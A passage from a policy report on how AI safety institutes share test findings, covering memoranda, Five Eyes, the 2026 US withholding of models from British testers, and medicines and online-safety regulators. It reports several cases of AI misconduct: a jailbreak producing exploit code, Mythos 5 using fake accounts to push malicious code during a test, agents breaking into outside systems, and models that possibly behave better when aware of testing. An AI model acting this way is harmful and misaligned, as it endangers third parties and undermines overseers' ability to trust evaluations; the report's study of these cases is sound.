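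The case for starting with public models was strong in 2024, but it is a weaker reason to stay with them now. Not every institute needed shared methods first, since the British and American institutes tested two unreleased models together in 2024, well before the Network had any guidance. The Network took 20 months to produce its first guidance, which covers one of the simplest kinds of test. Work on public models also cannot prepare an institute for some difficulties of a real pre-deployment test, such as having only a few days of access or handling a version with its safeguards removed.

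Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that evaluators could securely send details of successful jailbreaks to trusted parties, including the Network's members. The mission statement has no secrecy rules to protect such material, and the members' security arrangements differ. A developer might also object to the EU AI Office receiving evidence that it could use in enforcement. Sharing within a smaller group would be easier to arrange but would exclude the members that have the most trouble getting this information elsewhere.

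The members could still do much more with open-weight models, for example by organising a test like the British and American one of Kimi K3 with more members, at least two of which would run the same tasks. Developers are also taking up the multilingual work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the Network's multilingual report in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), in a discussion of how to test for weapons and hacking risks in different languages. Native speakers at the smaller institutes could contribute to such tests even if only a few members handled the most dangerous questions.

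## The bilateral agreements between institutes and what they let them share

Two institutes that want a closer exchange than the ten-member Network allows usually sign their own agreement. The British and American institutes did so in 2024, and smaller institutes followed in 2026. Australia signed memoranda with Canada and Britain in the first half of the year. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed one in July, as Khan reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. Australia has published the full text of its memorandum with Canada, which shows what such an agreement permits.

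### The memorandum between Australia and Canada

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is a 15-clause agreement between the industry ministries that host the two countries' institutes. Ayres and Charlton announced in *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* that Charlton had signed the memorandum at the AI summit in India, but the signatories in the published text are two officials, one from each ministry. The Canadian official signed on behalf of the head of Canada's institute.

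Clause 1 gives the purpose as a framework for technical cooperation on AI safety. Under Clause 2, cooperation between the ministries "may include" exchanging information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and coordinating their work on standards. It may also include staff exchanges and joint research on deepfakes, measurement and safeguards. The list covers almost any technical project but does not commit either side to any. It does not mention access to AI models.

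Clause 3 of the memorandum sets the only deadlines. Each ministry has 30 days to name the officials in charge, and together they have 180 days to write a workplan, which they do not have to publish. The clause also lets them make further "implementing arrangements", and any specific commitments would probably have to go there. Clause 4 leaves intellectual property to separate contracts, so the memorandum does not settle who may publish or license a test that Australian and Canadian researchers write together.

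Clause 5 allows the ministries to exchange information but does not authorise them to share classified, sensitive or protected material that carries a security classification. Canadian departments mark some sensitive business information "Protected", so the exclusion could cover a company's confidential test results even if they have nothing to do with national security. The ministries can make separate arrangements for particular exchanges, but these too would have to comply with both countries' laws.

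Under clause 6, each ministry is "expected" to keep confidential what the other supplies, including what its staff hear in conversation. National law and policy override this expectation. A ministry that intends to disclose something will try to give reasonable notice and will tell the recipient that the material is confidential, but it does not need the other ministry's consent. Developers are not parties to the memorandum and could not enforce the clause.

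Clause 7 excludes personal information unless the ministries make further arrangements. They might need such arrangements before sharing records of real users' conversations. Under clause 8, the ministries should coordinate before publishing anything about joint work, though neither has a veto. Clause 9 makes all activities subject to national law. Under clause 10, each ministry pays its own costs and neither has to spend anything extra, so the Australian institute would have to fund joint projects from its small budget.

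The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations (clause 12), so the ministries settle disputes by talking and cannot take them to a court (clause 11). They can amend it by written agreement (clause 14). It lasts until one side ends it (clause 13), which requires six months' notice (clause 15). Since the notice requirement is not binding either, a ministry could stop sharing the same day.

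The memorandum is still useful to staff in both institutes because they have their ministry's approval to work on joint projects and know whom to call. But they could have exchanged published methods without it, and they still need other permissions to exchange secrets.

### Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain and Australia signed their memorandum on 25 May 2026. Both governments have published summaries, but the full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare its confidentiality rules with those in the Canadian memorandum. The October agreement between Britain and Canada is a joint statement with no numbered clauses.

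| | Australia and Canada | Britain and Australia | Britain and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 (published) | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Public text | Full memorandum | Summaries | Joint statement |
| Joint testing | Joint work on tools and methods | Joint research on testing | "Coordinated evaluations", still being explored |
| Staff exchanges | Possible | Possible | Still being explored |
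| Classified information | Excluded | Unclear | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |

The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* emphasizes how attackers and defenders could use AI in cyberspace. The institutes plan to share research findings, good testing practice and information on what frontier models can do. They will also support the Network's work, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so most of the knowledge probably flowed from the UK to Australia at first.

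The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) goes further by providing for regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and test methods, and for work on standards that both countries would recognise.

Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations could get around some of the limits on sharing documents. A Canadian tester who spent six months at the UK institute would learn how its teams design and run a test, including much that nobody writes down. The tester would still have to keep developers' secrets after going home. In a coordinated evaluation, each institute could find a weakness for itself if the developer gave both access, as in the British and American tests of 2024. But Canada and the UK have agreed only to explore these ideas, and the developers would have to agree too.

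### Five Eyes as a channel for AI findings

Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of the UKUSA Agreement of 1946, under which Britain and the United States exchanged intercepted foreign communications and the results of codebreaking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022) says that Britain sponsored the entry of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that Australia formally joined in 1956. The public did not learn of the agreement until 2005. The main partners are the five countries' signals intelligence agencies, including GCHQ in Britain, the NSA in the United States and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada.

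The Five Eyes alliance already works on AI. The heads of its five cyber security agencies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The five countries' security ministers met in Sydney in August and, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which model characteristics might require extra government scrutiny. It is not publicly known whether the agencies exchange findings about particular unreleased models, and they would be unlikely to announce it if they did.

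Intelligence agencies can exchange more than two industry ministries can, partly because their staff have security clearances, their networks are built for secrets, and they have long-standing rules for handling each other's material. By convention, the agency that supplied a report decides who else may see it, which gives it much more control than the reasonable notice in the Australian and Canadian memorandum.

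In Britain the agencies also have a legal advantage. Under section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*, anyone may give information to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 for the purposes of that service's functions without breaching a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure. GCHQ may pass the information on for the proper discharge of its own functions, and the section does not limit it to recipients in Britain. This makes the section an information gateway, which a memorandum cannot create. Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, tax officials, who normally work under strict secrecy rules, need only a basic explanation of why the intelligence service wants the information to use this gateway.

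Disclosures through the gateway must still comply with data protection and surveillance law, according to the official notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*. They must also serve GCHQ's functions, which are mainly signals intelligence and the protection of information. A finding that a model can break into company networks fits these functions well, but a finding that it gives poor medical advice in French probably does not. The section permits disclosure but does not require it. A developer might stop supplying models if it learned that the UK institute had sent its secrets to GCHQ without asking, so the institute has good reason to seek consent even when the law does not require it.

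A finding may also stop at the foreign intelligence agency that receives it. Testers at Canada's institute could read a secret report from GCHQ only if they had clearances and the British agreed. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the country's intelligence community among its partners, so the two have at least a working link. Six of the Network's ten members are outside Five Eyes.

### Thurnherr's framework for deciding what to share

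*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide which information the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. Sharing benefits the two institutes. It can help governments agree on test methods, so that developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Other institutes can also contribute more if they do not have to repeat work already done. But developers may stop cooperating if their secrets spread, and a leak could help criminals or rival states.

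Users of the framework start with information that would be useful to share and consider whether it might be sensitive or proprietary (owned by a company). They then consider whether a leak could advance the development of more capable AI or increase risks to national security. They can answer each question with yes, no or unclear.

| Answers | Decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share with the Network by default | Testing standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
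| At least one unclear, neither yes | Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do |
| Yes to either | Keep back from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of security breaches at AI companies |

Thurnherr's second question is hard to answer. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers develop ways to bring out that ability, and a criminal could use the same methods. A rival can learn from a test result alone which line of research is worth pursuing. Research that makes a system safer often also makes it more reliable, and therefore more capable.

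Timing matters as much as content. Thurnherr would withhold a result from the Network before a model's release but consider sharing it afterwards, when the developer has less to lose. This is a sensible general rule, though Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that some results are much more sensitive than others.

A bigger problem is that the framework has no way to account for the harm to a partner country that isn't warned. Leaks about the most dangerous weaknesses could do the most harm, so institutes using the framework would tend to withhold their worst findings. Yet the UK government promised in 2023 that its institute would share results with countries where a model "will be deployed", if it could do so safely. A country about to receive a dangerous product has a stronger claim to a warning than one that is only interested in the research.

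### A weakness in an unreleased model

Suppose the UK institute is testing an unreleased American model. The institute's red team finds a short series of prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards and produces working attacks on software used by water companies. The developer plans to start selling the model in Canada in three weeks. Thurnherr would keep the finding from the Network but consider telling a trusted ally such as Canada. How much the British could tell the Canadians would depend on several permissions.

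The testers would first check what the developer has consented to, because they saw the model under a voluntary access agreement and have signed non-disclosure agreements. If the access agreement permits sharing with Canada, or the developer agrees when asked, they can send whatever the consent covers. The developer might allow a one-page warning that describes the problem and gives a repair date, but refuse to release the prompts. If it refuses altogether, the institute can send only what it knows independently of its confidential access, such as general advice on testing for attacks of this type. The institute can also press the developer to inform Canada directly, much as Anthropic has promised to do for Australia.

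A developer that agrees to share a test's conclusion may not have agreed to share the trade secrets in the test records. Developers sometimes tell testers how their safeguards work, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, so the records might reveal how a developer's filter decides which requests to block. The institute would have to remove those passages, but it could probably keep a description of what the attack achieved and how often it worked. The developer would also want to know whether Canadian law could force Canada's institute to publish what it received. Freedom of information laws usually protect trade secrets, but a company may not want to rely on an exemption.

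Next, the British government might classify the finding, since a hostile state could use a working attack on water systems. The institutes could not then share the report under a memorandum with the same terms as Australia's and Canada's. GCHQ could send it to CSE instead, and British law would allow this under section 19 even if the developer had refused consent. The two institutes could exchange only an unclassified version, which might advise water companies to keep the model away from their control systems. Writing and approving that version could take much of the three weeks. If the partner were Singapore, Britain could not use Five Eyes and would need some other agreement on handling classified material.

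Export controls could restrict the exchange further. American law can continue to apply to controlled technology after it leaves the United States, and can treat showing it to a foreigner as an export. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to restrict access by "foreign nationals" to two of Anthropic's models, NDTV reported. That term ordinarily includes Canadians and Britons, whatever their countries' intelligence ties. If a similar restriction covered this model, the UK institute probably could not let Canadian colleagues use it, and would need legal advice before sending them any technical details from the developer. The institute's own conclusion that the safeguards fail is less likely to count as controlled technology. It is harder to say whether working attack code would count, and Britain's own export rules might apply to it as well.

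The Canadian institute might receive only the model's name, the type of attack, a rough measure of its severity and the date of the planned repair. That would still be useful, because the institute cannot stop the sale and its main job would be to warn water companies and government buyers and to ask the developer good questions. Canadian testers would need the exact prompts to check the repair, but those prompts would also do the most damage if they leaked. The testers could look for the weakness themselves once the model is on sale, but by then attackers could too.

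### Whether the results belong to the institute

Thurnherr mostly treats sharing as the institutes' own choice. On this view, an institute can share over a developer's objection, but the company may be less helpful next time. The example suggests that the objection can also be a legal barrier. The UK institute designs its tests and writes its reports, but owning a report does not give it the right to share it. The 2024 memorandum with the United States reflects this by making information exchange subject to contracts.

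Public agreements with developers do little to settle who owns the results of joint work or who may pass them on. The memorandum between the Australian Government and Anthropic has no clause on either question. The developers' agreements with the UK institute may be more precise, but their full terms are not public.

Thurnherr's premise is strongest for open-weight models. The British and American institutes could publish their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release because they did not depend on confidential access from its developer. The premise is weakest when a company has supplied an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, along with documents on how those safeguards work. Institutes are then least likely to be free to share what they learn, even though these are the cases most likely to reveal something urgent.

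Thurnherr also assumes that both institutes are in countries with frontier AI companies and so have better access to information than others. That describes the United States well but Britain only partly. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and in 2026 the UK institute sometimes waited for access alongside the smaller institutes. Thurnherr expects the framework to need revision if the two institutes lose their information advantage or gain powers to compel companies. Such powers would not necessarily make sharing easier, as the narrow gateway in the EU's AI Act shows.

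The framework would be more useful if it first specified whose permission the institute needs. Access agreements could settle much of this in advance. A developer could allow the institute to send a short warning about any serious weakness to the governments of countries where the developer plans to sell the model. The developer would first have a few days to object to particular details, and the warning would leave out prompts and trade secrets. Developers might accept this more readily than open-ended sharing, because they would know beforehand what could leave the institute. The agreement would have to name the recipients, since a developer might accept a warning to Canada's institute but not to the EU AI Office.

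## The American request to withhold new models from British testers in 2026

Even a detailed agreement between an institute and a developer can fail if the developer's government objects. In 2026 the US government intervened twice in foreign access to American models that the UK institute wanted to test. In June it issued a legal order restricting all foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. By September it had informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving British testers access to new models.

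### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was public and blocked many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. A week later, a government minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both before release.

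On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

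The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It obeyed, but argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would stop all new releases if the same standard were applied generally.

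The order was based on export control law, under which the department can require a licence for sharing technology with foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known order of its kind under US export control law. Some export specialists doubted that it was lawful, because customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it anywhere. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, which left its legality unresolved.

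Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his officials lobby the White House over a weekend for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Although the legal restriction had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

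In late June, OpenAI also restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners, at the White House's request and without an order. The company called this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026).

British politicians and officials took the events of June as a warning. A House of Commons committee concluded in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

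### The missing model

Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. As before, the public could use Fable, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that only vetted partners could use Mythos. This time all the partners were American. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

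The UK institute was not among the first recipients. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. The institute's staff could use Fable 5.1 once it was public, like any other customer. But hacking tests depend heavily on seeing what a model can do with fewer safeguards, and staff could not test Fable that way.

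A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared a trend in which the institute would stop getting the most advanced models. Some officials suspected Anthropic had acted at Washington's request but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. Anthropic declined to comment.

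Only days earlier, by contrast, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement to ITPro. Either the White House had not yet made its request, or OpenAI had satisfied it by letting American testers go first, or OpenAI had ignored it. It is unclear which, because nobody has said publicly when the White House made the request.

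On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had been trying to arrange a meeting since July. He asked for an answer by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that month, possibly in reply, and acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He added that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, and could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint reported.

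De Zoete's argument is somewhat convincing. Leading developers often reach similar abilities within months of each other, so testers who see one company's best model can estimate what its rivals' models can do. The argument is less convincing for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and the institute would particularly want to test those abilities itself.

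### The report of 24 September

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The office is part of the White House, and its head, Sean Cairncross, was already helping to manage the US institute. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter.

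A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. The British government's public statement did not mention the request.

Officials on both sides confirmed the request, so it very probably happened, but its exact wording and scope are much less certain. Politico inferred from Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 that the company was complying, but nobody has said so on the record. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Other accounts of Politico's report name only Mythos 5.1 as withheld from the British, so it is unclear whether the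 institute tested the other three before release.

The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the release of Fable 5, whose safeguards the UK institute and the US government both tested in the weeks before launch. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, described the request as a change of policy. The official may have meant a policy adopted after June, or only that American testers should start first.

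The White House kept its framework for reviewing models secret, so outsiders cannot check this against it. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", MLex reported.

### Why a request was enough

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic could lawfully have sent Mythos 5.1 to London despite the request. The White House published no order to back the request, and its June executive order makes government review voluntary. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended, and there is no public sign that the Commerce Department imposed new ones on Mythos 5.1.

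AI companies could lawfully refuse to give the British institute a new model, because its access rests on voluntary agreements. The White House therefore only had to persuade the companies, without having to act against the institute or end its 2024 memorandum with the American one.

Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, says the companies had to choose between refusing the British and displeasing the White House. Britain could do little to punish a refusal, whereas in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market within hours. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second shutdown could have hurt the sale. On 30 June it had also promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to help its testers and computing power for joint research. Those promises gave Anthropic another reason to stay on good terms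 with the government, though none required it to make foreign testers wait.

Fear may not have been the companies' only motive. Both had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and they may have accepted that fewer people should have the newest models for a while. Neither has publicly explained its decision.

### The case for going first and the British reply

The senior American official gave two reasons: the United States should secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers are American. The first reason is stronger than it may look, because a model that can find flaws in an organisation's software endangers that organisation until it repairs them. Every additional copy or account increases the chance of a leak, and the UK institute often asks for versions with safeguards removed. During one of the institute's own tests, Mythos 5 used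 fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The official is not known to have cited the incident, and American companies also had accidents.

The developers' nationality is also relevant, because the US government would face much of the blame if an American model caused serious damage abroad. States commonly examine sensitive technology before sharing it with allies, and a short head start would disadvantage the British only slightly if American testers worked quickly.

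The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones and also need time to repair it. A second team can find weaknesses that the first missed, and American users also benefit when the developer fixes them. British testers can also draw on their own government's security information, which may differ from what the Americans know.

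Testing periods before a release are so short that an American head start could take up all the available time. The British would then get no access until after the launch, even though nobody had formally excluded them. The two governments tested Fable 5 during the same weeks, so the United States got both its own review and a second opinion from the British. That arrangement seems better for a partner as experienced as the UK institute. The American case is stronger against giving an unreleased model to a dozen governments at once.

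British ministers did not press these points in public. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute. Officials played down the request and stressed how closely the two countries worked together. An open quarrel would have weakened Burnham's proposal, and Starmer's lobbying in June had already shown how little pressure Britain could apply.

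### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give the UK institute models before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said publicly that the institute would be able to test the latest models. No named American official appears to have confirmed the change.

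Narayan's lobbying led to the restoration of British access to new models, according to the Telegraph's account in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On that evidence, ministers were responsible for the reversal. The two institutes or the companies may have helped privately, but there is no public sign of it.

Nobody has explained why Britain succeeded in October after failing in June. One likely reason is that it asked for less. In June it wanted an exemption from a legal order that affected every foreign country, and other allies would have demanded the same. In October the White House only had to drop a request about one institute. American policy was also changing. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new task force had told developers to report security incidents, and Reuters interpreted the White House's reversal as a softer approach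 to international work on AI safety.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the British had lacked Mythos 5.1 since its release on 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. It is not publicly known whether or when the institute received it.

The reversal allows companies to share models but does not require them to. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and neither the company nor the British government appears to have said whether the UK institute received it before release. Their silence is weak evidence either way. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing. The Cabinet Office made an exception for GPT-6 Astra when critics were questioning the institute's access.

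The institute and Anthropic were still working on related questions in late October. Both published findings on the Mythos 5 incident and found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. The published findings do not establish when the institute received the newer models.

### Technical ties and the developers' home government

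Some technical work between the two countries continued after the June dispute. The UK and US institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 about three weeks after the export controls ended. This shows only that specialists could still cooperate on a model that neither government was trying to protect.

The ties between specialists did not prevent the September request. American officials who wanted to stop British testing did not have to persuade the US institute to end relations with its partner. The ties may have helped to end the request, since a skilled institute gave Narayan a better argument, but this is speculation.

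Other foreign institutes are in a weaker position than Britain's, which had to wait despite its larger budget and Britain's close ties to Washington. The reports of the October reversal mention only Britain, so they do not show whether Japan's or Canada's institute would be treated the same way.

A country could reduce its dependence by developing its own models. The British government has committed £500 million to domestic AI companies and £1.1 billion to AI hardware, but producing a model that could replace the American ones would take years. An American company could also buy a successful British developer, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

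Britain might get quicker results by asking the White House to agree in writing that British tests may run alongside American ones, as they did for Fable 5. A president could still withdraw from the agreement, but would have to do so openly, and companies could cite the agreement the next time an official asked them to withhold a model.

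## How medicines and online safety regulators share confidential information

AI safety institutes can usually pass on only what developers and governments allow. Some regulators in other fields have firmer legal authority to share information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them, can legally give foreign agencies certain trade secrets without the company's consent. The FDA and its European counterparts now rely on each other's factory inspections. British law lets Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator, send companies' confidential information to selected regulators abroad. There is little public evidence that Ofcom has used this power, even during the investigations of the AI chatbot Grok in 2026.

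### The American law on trade secrets

Under the FDA's 1974 rules, any record it properly disclosed to one member of the public became available to everyone. The agency expressly declined to make an exception for foreign governments, so sharing a factory report with a European colleague could have opened it to the manufacturer's competitors. The rules later became less strict, and from 2003 the FDA had confidentiality agreements with European regulators. But it still could not send them full inspection reports, according to Center for Biosimilars' *FDA agrees to share full inspection reports with the European Union*.

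Congress changed this in 2012 by amending a section of the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title. The amended section allows the FDA to send trade secrets to a foreign government only after the FDA Commissioner certifies that the government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The Commissioner cannot delegate that decision. The foreign government must also promise in writing to keep the information secret until the company permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

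Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may send information about a factory inspection if the foreign government has the authority to obtain it by other means and will use it only for civil regulation. It may send other trade secrets as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that it may need to start one. To share these, the FDA needs reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health.

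The section also protects confidential information from abroad. Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a foreign agency would hesitate to send a sensitive report if it expected the report to be published. The FDA may refuse to release certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily, in confidence and under a written agreement. This protection lasts for the period stated in the agreement, or for 36 months if it states none. Congress and the courts can still demand the material.

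### The confidentiality commitment of 2017

The FDA first used the new authority for the EU five years later. On 23 August 2017 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that it, the European Commission and the FDA had signed a new confidentiality commitment, PharmTech reported. The FDA has published the European side's promises in full.

The EMA and the Commission's health department could not promise absolute secrecy, because EU law gives the public a right to see official documents. They promised to rely in good faith on the exceptions to that right, including those for commercial interests and inspections. If a court or parliament tries to obtain the FDA's information, the EMA and the department will inform the FDA promptly, unless this would harm the inquiry. They will also tell the FDA of any change in EU law that affects their ability to keep the commitment.

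When the FDA shares trade secrets from inspections, the European side may use them only for civil and administrative regulation. It may pass them to a national medicines agency only if that agency has its own arrangement with the FDA, so the FDA knows which agencies could receive them. The EMA must tell the FDA promptly when it shares them.

Neither side intended the text to create legal rights or obligations. FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments* explains that a commitment must exist before the FDA can share non-public information, but that it never obliges either side to send any. In these respects a commitment resembles the memoranda between AI institutes, but much more law supports it. The American statute requires the commitment before the FDA can send trade secrets, and FDA employees who improperly disclose non-public information can face criminal penalties. The owner of the information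 can also sue the agency and its staff for damages.

### Recognising each other's inspections

Full reports let European and American inspectors see what their counterparts had found, but to stop inspecting the same factories twice, they also had to accept those findings. The two sides had signed an agreement on this in 1998 but never fully implemented it, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They amended it in 2017, after several years of pilot projects.

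The inspections check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as cleanliness, equipment and record-keeping. Each side first assessed whether the other could inspect to an equivalent standard. The EU had only the FDA to assess, and in June 2017 it confirmed that the agency had the "capability, capacity and procedures" to do this. Because member states carry out the EU's inspections, the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries.

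Recognition took effect on 1 November 2017, before the FDA had finished assessing the EU's national authorities. By then it had approved the authorities of seven of the EU's present 27 members, and by the end of 2018 it had approved 19. It approved Germany's in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, on 11 July. The assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

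EU countries no longer repeat the FDA's inspections of American factories, and they expect the FDA not to repeat theirs. Since July 2019, importers have also not had to retest each batch of human medicine from the United States if the manufacturer tested it there and supplied a certificate. In *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, the Belgian medicines agency (FAMHP) expected the change to free staff and money for other work. The size of the benefit is unclear because neither FAMHP nor the EMA reports how many inspections were avoided or how much was saved.

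The agencies have extended the system slowly. In May 2023 the EU recognised the FDA's inspections of factories that make veterinary medicines, and the FDA recognised 16 member states. The FDA took another three years to recognise the rest. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to decide case by case whether to rely on the FDA's inspections in other countries. Vaccines for people and medicines in clinical trials remain outside the system. Both sides can still inspect a factory in the other's territory whenever they think it necessary.

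### Ofcom's information gateway

Before 2023, Ofcom could share information abroad when this helped it do its own job, but it had little power to share information to help a foreign regulator. Section 114 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows it to give an overseas regulator information Ofcom holds for its online safety work, but only to help with that regulator's similar functions or a related criminal case.

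A disclosure under section 114 does not breach a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions, so Ofcom does not need the company's permission. The recipient may use the information only for the purpose Ofcom disclosed it for and may not pass it on, unless Ofcom consents or a court orders otherwise. The section does not override data protection law or the rules on information from the intelligence services.

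Ministers decide which regulators can receive information in this way. They named the first six in January 2024:

- the European Commission;
- Australia's eSafety Commissioner;
- Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán;
- France's media regulator, Arcom;
- Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur;
- the Netherlands' consumer and market authority.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Online Safety (List of Overseas Regulators) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes how the government chose the listed overseas regulators. The government considered Ofcom's needs and existing relationships, and whether each regulator enforced a dedicated online safety law, had legal protection for its independence and upheld human rights. Ofcom keeps full discretion over whether to share information with them.

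The UK AI Security Institute's usual partners could not use this gateway, because a recipient must have functions that correspond to Ofcom's. The European Commission enforces both the EU's online platform law and its AI Act. If Ofcom sent it evidence for a platform case, the Commission would need permission from Ofcom or a court to use that evidence against an AI model provider.

### The Grok investigations

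In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, develops Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok had generated more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to depict children. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records that authorities in many countries reacted within days. The table lists the main actions in January and February.

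| Place | Authority | Action | On Ofcom's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | eSafety Commissioner | Asked X for details of its safeguards | Yes |
| Brazil | Consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors | Gave xAI 30 days to stop the images | No |
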